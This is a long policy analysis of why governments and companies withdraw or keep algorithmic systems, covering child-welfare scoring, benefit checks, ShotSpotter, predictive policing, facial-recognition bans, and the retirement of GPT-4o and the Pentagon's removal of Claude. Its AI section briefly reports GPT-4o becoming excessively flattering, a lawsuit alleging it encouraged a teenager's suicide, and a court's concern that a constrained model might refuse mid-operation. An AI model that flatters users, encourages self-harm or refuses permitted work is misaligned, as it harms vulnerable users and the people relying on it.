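When somebody reports a child at risk, a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have consulted a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the authorities are to later remove the child from home. Oregon's Department of Human Services built a similar tool and introduced it in 2018.

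In April 2022 the Associated Press publicised Carnegie Mellon University research on the Allegheny tool. Within weeks Oregon's managers told staff that the hotline would stop using the state's own tool at the end of June. Nobody had sued, and no Oregon family had shown that a score led to a wrong investigation. The state replaced the tool with Structured Decision Making, a set of guided questions that child-welfare agencies elsewhere already used. No family received compensation, and few could have known that the tool had scored them.

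Oregon's tool was easy to drop. The state's own researchers had built it, so there was no vendor to object. Hotline workers still made every decision, so they had stayed in practice. The tool brought in no money, and a substitute was available. A department spokesman also said the tool would not fit the new screening process, which suggests that publicity may have hastened a change already under way.

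Allegheny County, where the criticism applied, kept its tool. In the Carnegie Mellon study, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. Workers overrode enough scores to reduce the gap to 9 points. County officials objected that nobody had intended the algorithm to decide alone. They could also cite an independent 2019 evaluation by Stanford University researchers, which found small gains in identifying children who needed help and no increase in racial disparities.

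The county has changed the model since launching it, so critics of the first version can be told that it is no longer in use. Repairing the tool rather than withdrawing it may be the right response. If workers make better decisions with the tool than without it, keeping it was not a mistake and is not a sign of withdrawal aversion. The evidence does not settle whether they do, but it does show that the same research led another owner to give up a tool copied from the county's, while the county kept the original.

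### Systems stopped before use

Two of the researchers behind the Allegheny tool, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had earlier worked on a model for New Zealand that would have used government records to predict which children were likely to suffer abuse. In 2015 officials proposed to test it by scoring newborns and waiting two years, without acting on the scores, to see which predictions came true. Anne Tolley, the minister responsible, refused, writing on the proposal that the children were not "lab rats".

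One minister was able to make that refusal alone. No family had lost anything, so there was no redress to arrange, and social workers carried on as before. But the minister was refusing a study in which officials would have watched children they believed to be in danger, and such a study is easier to refuse than a tool for helping them. Comparing the two cases therefore does not isolate the effect of deployment, even though some of the same people built both models.

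Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, wanted to find vulnerable children before anyone reported a problem. Its model gave families points: 3,000 for a parent's mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. Using it on residents required an exemption from Danish law. In early 2018, when the national government proposed extending the approach across the country, newspapers printed the points, which made the model easy to criticize. The government shelved its bill by the end of the year, and Gladsaxe never received the exemption. A municipal laptop holding data on about 20,000 residents was stolen that December, which probably weakened Gladsaxe's case.

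The most recent example is from Britain. In November 2026, newspapers reported that the government had scrapped a plan to check benefit claimants' bank accounts. The government had been pursuing two kinds of check, and the reports concerned only one of them.

The larger scheme covers people who already receive benefits. A Conservative government tried to introduce it in a bill that fell when the prime minister called the 2024 election. By then, more than 170,000 people had signed a petition against the plan, according to the Big Issue. Campaigners called the bill's failure a "huge win" and said the idea should never return, but it returned within a year. An Act passed in 2025 under Labour lets the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) compel banks to provide information about accounts that receive universal credit, pension credit, or employment and support allowance, according to Sullivan's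 guide for welfare advisers.

This scheme is now in use on a small scale. The DWP published a code of practice in May 2026. In a written answer on 2 November, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a minister confirmed that the department had issued its first notice. The minister would not name the institution that received it, partly because the details might help people evade the checks, but expected the scheme eventually to reach nearly everyone on the three benefits. A second answer published by UK Parliament, dated 9 November, said the department was still in a "test-and-learn phase".

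The abandoned plan covered only applicants for universal credit. In March 2025 Civil Service World's *Spring Statement* reported that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, intended to increase checks on potential claimants and that new bank checks, due to begin in 2026, would save £200 million in 2029–30. This appears to be the plan that her successor, John Healey, has dropped. *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026) describes a scheme that would have let officials see applicants' savings. There is no sign that officials had begun to use it.

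So in a single month the government dropped the checks it had not started and continued those already running. Both kinds of check are simpler than a risk-scoring tool, and the department has promised that a person will take part in any decision that may affect someone's benefits. The two cases share a department, a governing party and a purpose, but other differences could explain why only one was dropped. Healey was dropping a predecessor's idea, whereas the checks on existing claimants rest on an Act of Parliament, and fraud among people already receiving payments may be a bigger problem.

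The government also drew criticism for giving up a plan it had never used. In the opinion article *Labour still has an addiction to welfare spending*, Jeffery (2026) called the decision a U-turn and observed that it let the Conservatives accuse Labour of surrender. He cited a poll in which 54% of Britons wanted lower welfare spending, up from 41% a year earlier. Critics will call a minister soft on fraud for declining to add a control as well as for removing one.

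### How long each system lasted

The table sets the earliest well-documented warning against the decision that ended each system.

| System | In use | Early warning | Who stopped it | Time from warning to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | Department lawyers, late 2014 | Government, facing a test case, November 2019 | Nearly 5 years |
| SyRI | 2014–2020 | Council of State, 2014 | District Court of The Hague, February 2020 | More than 5 years |
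| Dutch childcare-benefits model | 2013–2019 | Tax-office lawyer, March 2017 | Tax administration, 2019 | About 2 years |
| Arkansas home care | 2016–2018 | Beneficiaries, 2016 | State court, May 2018 | About 2 years |
| Idaho care budgets | 2011–2016 | Lawsuit, January 2012 | Federal court, March 2016 | About 4 years |
| Oregon child-welfare screening | 2018–2022 | Press report on Allegheny's tool, April 2022 | State agency, June 2022 | About 2 months |
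| Allegheny County screening | Since 2016 | Published criticism by 2018 | Nobody | Still in use |
| New Zealand child-abuse model | Never | Objection to the proposed study, 2015 | Minister, 2015 | Immediate |
| Gladsaxe model | Never | Press reports, early 2018 | National government, late 2018 | Under a year |
| British checks on benefit applicants | Apparently never | Uncertain | Chancellor, reported November 2026 | About 20 months after announcement |
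| British checks on existing claimants | Since 2026, as a test | Petition against the earlier bill, by May 2024 | Nobody | Still in use |

The last column depends heavily on the choice of starting date. Virginia Eubanks criticised the Allegheny tool at length in her book *Automating Inequality* in 2018, the year Oregon launched its version. If we count from then, Oregon took four years, which is close to Idaho's figure. Counting from the public outcry reduces Robodebt's figure from nearly five years to under three. The order of the cases is therefore less certain than it appears, but a gap remains between the systems that officials withdrew voluntarily and those they withdrew only after a court case.

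### Deployment, visibility and money

Publicity about harm was neither sufficient nor necessary to end a system. Newspapers were reporting on Robodebt's victims by January 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. This is strong evidence against the idea that the deployed systems lasted because their harm was hard to see. Oregon's tool was gone in two months, although it had no known victims.

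Being able to see how a system works seems to matter more. Anyone could understand that Gladsaxe planned to give a family 300 points for missing the dentist, and Tolley could read the design of the study she refused. By contrast, the Dutch government kept SyRI's risk model secret, Idaho called its formula a trade secret, and lawyers in Arkansas had to question witnesses in court to find the errors.

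This visibility depends partly on whether the system has been deployed. Before deployment, the owner often needs an exemption, a vote or a signature, and has to explain the system to get it. Once the system is running, the owner already has what it needs, so critics have to extract the explanation. In Arkansas, for example, the department lost its case because it had skipped the public explanation it owed at the start. If this is right, requiring owners to keep explaining their systems would remove some of the advantage that deployment gives them.

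Governments also tended to defend the systems that saved them money. Robodebt and the two home-care algorithms did so by taking money from the people they assessed, and all three governments fought to keep them. Oregon's tool saved nothing, and SyRI had produced no results worth defending. The British plan for checks on applicants is an exception, since it was forecast to be worth £200 million a year, but the government had not yet received any of that money. This fits the idea that people defend gains they already have more strongly than forecast gains, but a new chancellor with different priorities would explain it equally well.

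The long delays in withdrawing these systems are hard to justify by people's reliance on them. The states that ran home-care algorithms had the strongest case for needing a replacement, because they still had to decide how many hours of care each person would get. Nobody outside the government relied on Robodebt, and the agency already knew how to request payslips. The Australian government had the weakest case for needing time, yet it defended its system for longer than Arkansas did.

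The refusals in New Zealand and Denmark did not require a court ruling, but they were not permanent either. Members of the team behind the New Zealand model had a related tool running in Pennsylvania a year after Tolley's decision, and British campaigners who celebrated in 2024 saw bank checks begin in 2026. Refusing a system may be politically easy partly because its supporters can try again. A vendor or agency that loses a working system can also try again, as the successor to SyRI suggests, but in the meantime it has to give up something it already had.

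## Case histories: policing tools

In the welfare cases, journalists and courts could eventually name people whom a system had harmed, while its benefit was a sum in a budget. Chicago's gunshot detectors were largely the opposite case, because supporters could name wounded people whom an alert might have helped, while the drawbacks were spread thinly over tens of thousands of police call-outs. The city removed the detectors in 2024 anyway, and its politicians have argued about bringing them back ever since.

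### How Chicago dropped ShotSpotter

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on rooftops and street lights. When several of them pick up a bang, software works out where it came from by comparing when the sound reached each one. An algorithm and then a human reviewer judge whether it was a gunshot. If they decide it was, the company alerts the police, usually within about a minute. Chicago used the system from 2017 to 2024, only in neighbourhoods on its South and West Sides.

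In August 2018, Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for ShotSpotter, with sensors covering 117 square miles, according to Reason's *Chicago Audit Finds ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence of Gun Crimes*. The police asked for an extension in November 2020 and got it a month later, Fox News reported. Opposition grew the following spring after an alert led to an encounter in which police killed a 13-year-old, Adam Toledo, according to *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (2024). When the city's inspector general published a critical audit in August 2021, the extension had already committed the city until 2023.

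Brandon Johnson promised to end Chicago's ShotSpotter contract when he ran for mayor in 2023. After he won, he kept the service running, and when a further extension was about to expire in February 2024, he extended it again. WBEZ's *Mayor Johnson to end ShotSpotter deal after summer* (2024) reported that police would keep the alerts through the summer, when shootings peak, and through the Democratic National Convention. If Johnson thought the system was ineffective, he had little safety reason to keep it for the most violent months. He may have wanted to give the police time to adjust, but the delay also meant that nobody could blame a violent summer on his decision to switch it off.

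Most of the city council wanted to keep the system. It voted 34 to 14 to demand a council vote before sensors were removed from any ward (WTTW News, *City Council Votes 34-14 to Endorse Effort*). In September, days before the contract ended, it voted 33 to 14 to pass an ordinance that would have let the police superintendent sign a new one. Johnson said he would veto it (CBS News, *ShotSpotter contract with City of Chicago is expiring. What happens next?*). The alerts stopped on 23 September, and the company then began taking down roughly 2,000 sensors.

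Johnson could defy the system's 33 supporters on Chicago's council, two-thirds of its members, because the contract was due to lapse. He did not have to win a vote to remove the system, whereas his opponents had to get somebody to sign a new contract. In Detroit, by contrast, renewal depended on the council. WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026) reports that the council approved a $2.1 million renewal of the same product in June 2026 by 5 votes to 4, so one switched vote would have ended the service.

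### The evidence on each side

The inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Columbia Chronicle's *Chicago Inspector General report questions ShotSpotter's value; ACLU concerned* reported that police found evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 alerts (9.1%), and that 1,056 (2.1%) led directly to an investigatory stop, in which officers briefly detain a suspect. That is about 97 alerts and two stops a day. At the contract's average price of $11 million a year, each alert cost the city roughly $310 and each alert that produced evidence about $3,400, excluding police time. Johnson said the city had spent $100 million on "walkie-talkies on a stick", but six years at $11 million come to $66 million.

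The 9.1% doesn't measure accuracy, because a gunman can leave before the police arrive and officers searching in the dark can miss a cartridge case. SoundThinking, which makes ShotSpotter, replied in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the audit covered how police used the alerts, not how well the system detected gunfire. It also pointed out that the inspector general had called the data incomplete and doubted whether anyone could yet judge the system's worth. That is a fair objection to treating the audit as proof of failure, but the city had extended the contract without the records it needed to tell whether the system worked.

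The audit also described officers who cited frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping someone there. The count of 1,056 would exclude these stops, because no single alert caused them.

The economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares found that Chicago's gunshot sensors slowed police responses to the most urgent 911 calls. The city had installed the sensors district by district, so they could compare calls before and after the sensors arrived with calls from districts that did not yet have them. In districts with sensors, dispatchers sent officers about a minute later and officers arrived nearly two minutes later, probably because officers were busy answering the sensors' alerts. A caller who waits longer for help has no way of knowing whether the sensors were the cause.

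Research elsewhere gives little reason to think that the system reduces shootings. Mitchell Doucette and colleagues compared 68 large American counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides, though sensors cover only part of a county, so a countywide average could hide a local effect. Eric Piza and colleagues found that police in Kansas City, Missouri, collected more ballistic evidence where they had sensors, but that the number of people shot did not fall.

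Supporters mostly relied on individual cases. In August 2024, Chicago police reached a murder scene only because of a ShotSpotter alert, since nobody had called 911, according to Hecke (2026), in *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology*. A month after the shutdown, The Washington Times (2024) reported that several gunshot victims had died since the city gave up the system. Cases like these show that an alert can be the only notice police get of a shooting, but not how many people the system saved. The August victim died despite the alert, some of the later victims would have died anyway, and Type Investigations (2024) found that ShotSpotter had routinely missed shootings in the area it covered.

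### What happened to crime afterwards

Homicides in Chicago fell by about 29% in 2025, the first full year without the system, and by about 32% in the areas that once had sensors, according to WTTW News' *80% of Chicago Voters Say State Lawmakers Should Tax Millionaires* (2026), which cites an analysis by the sociologist Rob Vargas. Violent crime kept falling in 2026.

The removal may still have done harm. Homicides also fell by 21% across 40 large American cities, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Homicide Falls Sharply in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Experts interviewed for Pew's *Why Are Homicides Declining Across the United States* (2026) could not say which measures were responsible. Without the shutdown, Chicago's homicides might have fallen by 29%, or by 33%.

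The number of homicides is also a poor test of the supporters' best argument, which is that alerts bring help sooner to people who have already been shot. Testing that argument requires the share of shooting victims who die, which we can estimate roughly from University of Chicago Crime Lab (2025) figures. By 12 December the city had recorded 565 homicides in 2024 and 397 in 2025. Non-fatal shootings fell by 795 victims, or 35%, which implies about 2,270 victims in 2024 and 1,475 in 2025. Homicides therefore made up roughly 20% of the combined total in 2024 and 21% in 2025.

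That small rise is in the direction supporters would expect, and if the share had stayed the same, about 24 fewer people would have died. But a difference of this size could easily be chance. The figures also include stabbings and cover the whole city, and the sensors were still running for most of 2024. A proper test would follow people shot in the old sensor districts before and after September 2024 and compare them with people shot elsewhere. Without that test, the crime figures rule out a disaster but not a few dozen avoidable deaths a year.

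### The campaign to bring it back

In February 2025 Johnson's administration began looking for a replacement gunshot-detection system, and nine companies bid, including SoundThinking. By November 2025 officials had sent a recommendation to the chief procurement officer, but a year later the city had still not signed a contract (Hecke, 2026, *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago*). In June 2026 some of the mayor's allies on the council were questioning whether the city needed such a system at all (ABC7 Chicago, 2026, *Chicago's search for ShotSpotter replacement stalls amid delays from Procurement Department*).

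The pressure rose before the mayoral election due in February 2027. On 20 October 2026, shortly before a council hearing on the delay, the administration announced a trial in six police districts. Nobody from the administration attended the hearing (Hecke, 2026, *Facing City Council grilling, Johnson administration suddenly announces gunshot detection 'pilot'*). In an advisory referendum two weeks later, just over 72% of voters supported restarting gunshot detection. The wording probably helped, because the ballot question described a technology that "informs first responders when gunshots are detected" and didn't mention its price or false alarms.

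The administration then halted the trial, saying it would test several companies' products instead of one. Lum (2026) reported in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* that on 18 November the council gave the procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. The vote was 43 to 7, according to Focal News' *Chicago City Council to Weigh Divvy Contract Extension and Gunshot Detection Pilot* (2026), and in early December more than half of the council were asking Johnson to turn the old equipment back on while the search continued, which would make the withdrawal temporary.

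The vendor, SoundThinking, has not given up either. In April 2026 it paid for a survey of 616 likely Chicago voters. The company wrote in *What Chicago Voters Think About Gunshot Detection, and Why We Asked* that it chose Chicago because the city is about the most politically contested market for the technology.

The campaign reflected support among residents and aldermen as well as a company's interest in protecting its sales. WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) describes a poll of 1,108 adults in which 69% thought such a system would probably get police to shootings faster and 59% thought it would send them to places where nobody had fired, so at least 28% believed both. Black and Latino respondents, and people on the South and West Sides, supported the technology more than white respondents and people on the North Side did, and worried less about its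 side effects. Fourteen of the 18 Black aldermen had voted to keep ShotSpotter, according to the Chicago Crusader's *Black Aldermen vote to help Chicago keep ShotSpotter*.

The theory of concentrated gains and scattered harms fits this case poorly, because the people most exposed to the extra police stops were also the most likely to want the system. They were not unanimous. The 8th District Police Council's *Public Comment on the Future of ShotSpotter* (2024) asked the mayor to extend the contract, while the 12th Police District Council (2024) welcomed its end. But many residents seem to have weighed the stops against the shootings and preferred to keep the sensors. They may also have grown attached to the sensors because they already had them. The poll cannot separate these explanations, because the parts of the city that never had sensors also have far fewer shootings.

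### LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles

Los Angeles police gave up two prediction programmes with much less resistance. The first, Operation LASER, began in 2011. One part of it marked out small zones for extra patrols. The other gave people five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for each recent police contact. Officers then received bulletins about the people with the highest scores. If officers stopped a man with 15 points four times because he was on a bulletin, his score would rise to 19, even if he had done nothing wrong.

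Stop LAPD Spying, a local campaign group, sued for records of the LASER programme. The police department suspended its bulletins on chronic offenders in August 2018. In March 2019 the inspector general of the city's police commission reported that divisions had chosen people inconsistently, and that 44% of those listed had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The police chief, Michel Moore, ended the rest of LASER in April.

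PredPol was a commercial product that forecast burglaries and car thefts in 500-by-500-foot squares. The Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general could not tell from the department's data whether it had reduced crime. The police chief, Michel Moore, dropped it in April 2020, saying the department could not afford it after the pandemic squeezed its budget. Campaigners credited their own pressure. Both may be right, and a budget cut lets a chief drop a criticised tool without agreeing with its critics.

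Nobody in Los Angeles organised a movement to restore either programme. No resident could point to a burglary that PredPol had prevented, because a prevented burglary has no victim. A gunshot alert, by contrast, can lead police to a wounded person. A tool's survival may therefore depend more on how visible the people it helps are than on how much good it does.

The technology outlasted both decisions. The department's next strategy, called data-informed community-focused policing, still used data to choose areas for attention, and critics called it the old practice with a new label. PredPol had other customers, and in 2021 the company renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a crime that was later reported. By then the company was closing, and *Wired* had reported that its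 engineers, patents and customers were moving to SoundThinking.

ShotSpotter had renamed itself SoundThinking that April. It already sold patrol-planning software, now called ResourceRouter, which grew out of HunchLab, a PredPol rival it had bought in 2018. A new owner may have improved or discarded Los Angeles's old algorithm, and this history doesn't prove that it is still running somewhere. But a council member who looks up ResourceRouter will not easily find what auditors and journalists learned about PredPol. Critics who spent years documenting one product have to start over with the next, while the company keeps its engineers and customer list.

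### Bans that did not last

In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the state legislature specifically approved it. The ban took effect that July and lasted a year. The law that replaced it allows police to use the technology for listed purposes. The algorithm must have scored at least 98% for accuracy across demographic groups in federal tests, and a match alone does not justify an arrest.

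New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising, the council voted 4 to 2 to allow it in investigations of violent crime. The ordinance allowed only searches for particular suspects, but *The Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that a private network of more than 200 cameras had been scanning faces in the street for two years and sending live alerts to officers' phones. The police superintendent had paused the alerts a month earlier. A council member then proposed to make live scanning legal.

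Detectives in Norfolk, Virginia, had tried the facial-recognition service Clearview AI before the ban, and New Orleans police had obtained searches through state and federal partners, so neither place is a pure example of never deploying the technology. These are also two of the best-known reversals, so they cannot show how often bans fail. San Francisco's 2019 ban has lasted much longer, though *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other agencies to run searches for them at least five times.

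Surprisingly, Chicago's withdrawal has so far been harder to undo than either ban, though it was also harder to achieve. Virginia's ban lasted 12 months and New Orleans's 19, while Chicago had gone more than 26 months without gunshot detection by December 2026, despite a hostile council and a lost referendum. The practical difficulty of going back probably explains much of this. Once the law allowed it, a detective in New Orleans could send a photograph to a state office that already had the software. In Chicago, the difficulty of switching had favoured keeping ShotSpotter until the company began taking down its sensors, and then it favoured doing without the system. The city now has to choose a vendor, sign a contract and put up sensors across a large area, and a reluctant mayor can slow down each step.

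## Case histories: general-purpose AI models

Chicago could drop its gunshot detectors only when a contract lapsed, and workers then had to take down some 2,000 sensors. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user in an afternoon, without asking a council or a court. In August 2025, OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that people used for anything from writing software to talking through a bad day, but it restored access for paying users within a week.

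### OpenAI and GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. Wu (2026) calculated in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it remained the default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. The software developer Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. Users lost the old models as soon as their accounts got GPT-5, and their old conversations opened in the new model.

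Users immediately protested the removal of GPT-4o. By Sunday 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the model would return, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. OpenAI restored it for paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath that dropping GPT-4o so abruptly had been "a miss" (*ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*, 2025).

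On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT a second time, on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) explained that the company had restored the model because some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models now had more personality and more settings for tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Business customers could keep the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and software developers could still use it through the API, the interface that connects other companies' programs to OpenAI's models.

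The 0.1% figure makes the group sound smaller than it was. Out of every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a day, it represents 100,000. Only paying customers could still choose GPT-4o, so if one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. OpenAI had also helped reduce the number. After August people had to pay for GPT-4o and select it from a menu, and Wu records that from September ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever one the user had chosen. A developer that changes the default first and removes the old model months later will face fewer objectors than one that does both on the same day.

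### What the objectors argued

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or a source of comfort, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Users' rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 14.9% of the rest, and in 52% of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced". The last group is small, but the pattern suggests that part of the anger was about how OpenAI removed the model and could have been avoided.

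Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, of which about 22,900 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Trust or a continuing relationship appeared in 37% of these, users' rights in 29% and the lack of an equivalent alternative in 28%. Hardly anyone asked for compensation. These percentages are rough, because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the disputed model, and has so far checked its sorting of only 200 posts against a human's judgement. Both studies also describe campaigners rather than typical users. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each on average.

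*Keep4o* supporters often said that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of successive GPT models, treats the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new models were less capable. That is too sweeping, since some objectors had built their work around GPT-4o. Grief is also a real harm, even if the new model is better by every other measure. Only withdrawal can cause this harm, because nobody would have missed GPT-4o if OpenAI had never released it.

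Critics worried about the same warmth that these users valued. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement.

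That argument alone would count any product's loyal customers as evidence against it. To find out whether the attachment was harmful, researchers would have to follow users after the removal and see whether they did better or worse. OpenAI did not mention harm in its January announcement. If it had called GPT-4o unsafe, people would have asked why it had brought the model back five months earlier.

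Protest was louder over the February retirement than over the August removal, which OpenAI had reversed, and Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement. OpenAI did not reverse the retirement, perhaps because it faced a smaller group of users, had given them some warning, or could point to improved replacements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described people making their own substitutes, and the campaign was still active in October.

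### The Defense Department and Claude

The US Defense Department's removal of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, took much longer. Claude was the first such model on the military's classified networks, an Anthropic spokesperson said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). It was also part of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that militaries use for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Maven relied on many prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, which cites Reuters.

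Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Department of Defense insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that law and policy already barred the uses Anthropic feared and that people had to trust the military at some level (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Axios summarised the counter-argument that surveillance law did not anticipate AI. The department is already allowed to collect social media posts and gun permits, and AI could make that power much more intrusive.

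On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon formally named the company a supply-chain risk on 5 March, "effective immediately". Yet the military reportedly used Claude in the Iran war after Trump's order (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

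Citing the BBC, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026) reported that the department had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but missed the date because Claude was built into several systems. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved, including all of Maven "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the department had stopped using Claude, about five weeks late and just over seven months after Trump's order. Qué! complained in *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) that nobody had explained the delay, but the number of systems involved seems to explain it.

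The department withdrew Claude because it objected to the limits on what it could do with the model, not because the model had harmed the public. The case therefore cannot show how governments respond to evidence of harm, but it does show how hard removal can be even when the people in charge badly want it. The president and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had both demanded the withdrawal, and no council or budget committee obstructed them.

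The courts did not delay the switch either. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the measures against Anthropic but left the department free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation by 2 votes to 1 in a separate challenge under a different law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic, which disagreed with the decision and was considering its options, says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The lawsuits were about whether the government could punish a supplier, while its right to change suppliers was never seriously in doubt.

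Replacing Claude therefore probably took most of the seven months. The department could have switched Claude off in March, but would have lost the model's help during a war, so the delay partly reflects how much it valued uninterrupted service. Private contractors had to change too. An investor told CNBC that ten defence companies his firm backed had pulled back from using Claude for military work and were replacing it (Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*).

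The same dispute also prevented a deployment. In December 2025 the department announced GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give AI models to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and officials said Claude would follow, but the dispute ended that plan, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Nobody had used Claude on the portal, so users had no work to move. They carried on with Gemini until OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived in August 2026.

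The two cases are unusually comparable because they involved the same model, department and dispute. Keeping Claude off the portal meant abandoning a plan, while removing it from classified systems took more than half a year of testing and migration. But the portal was for unclassified work and had another model from the start, so deployment itself may not explain all of the difference.

Michael called the transition "great" and said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and that Grok was faster. He had argued the department's side of the dispute, so he had reason to play down the drawbacks. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals.

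### Scheduled retirement

Developers also retire old models routinely. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or the law requires a faster shutdown. For example, OpenAI gave notice on 2 June 2026 that an image model would shut down on 1 December, 182 days later, and named two replacements. ChatGPT users have had much less warning. They had none in August 2025 and 15 days in early 2026, and they are getting 31 days before the standard voice mode ends on 11 December 2026.

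The dates in many API model names help in estimating how long each version lasted. The table uses shutdown dates from Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) and the technology blog Private DevOps.

| Version | Dated | API shutdown | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 months |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | January 2024 | October 2026 | 33 months |
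| GPT-4o (first version) | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | December 2026 | 14 months |

Lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, but the table exaggerates the trend. A version from August 2025 that shuts down by December 2026 can have lasted at most 16 months, and newer versions that last longer are not in the table yet. Still, this version of GPT-5 will have lasted less than half as long as GPT-4, and both were flagship models.

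These shutdowns seem to cause much less anger than the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The main reason is that a replacement reduces the loss. Suppose a company earns an extra $100,000 a month by using a model. If the developer removes the model without a replacement, the company loses all of that. If a successor brings in $98,000 a month and costs $10,000 to test and install, the company loses $12,000 in the first month and $2,000 a month afterwards. If the successor is even slightly better than the old model, the company eventually comes out ahead.

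Whether a new model is an adequate replacement for a withdrawn one depends on the user. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, the new model was probably enough for someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet, but someone who thought of GPT-4o as a friend lost nearly everything they valued in it.

Routine retirement also avoids the usual opposition from a vendor protecting its contract, because the vendor is the one ending the model. The vendor no longer has to run the old version, and it keeps the customer's payments if the customer moves to the new one. Customers know from the start that versions expire, so they can plan for the change.

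The exceptions fit this explanation. The October 2026 shutdown included fine-tuned models, which customers had trained further on their own examples, and Digital Matters warned that these models would not come back. These customers must repeat the training on another model and may get different results. Some ChatGPT users have also started a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), because they do not accept the new voice mode as a substitute for the one they know. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, postponed the retirement of some GPT-4o deployments from March to October 2026, according to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*.

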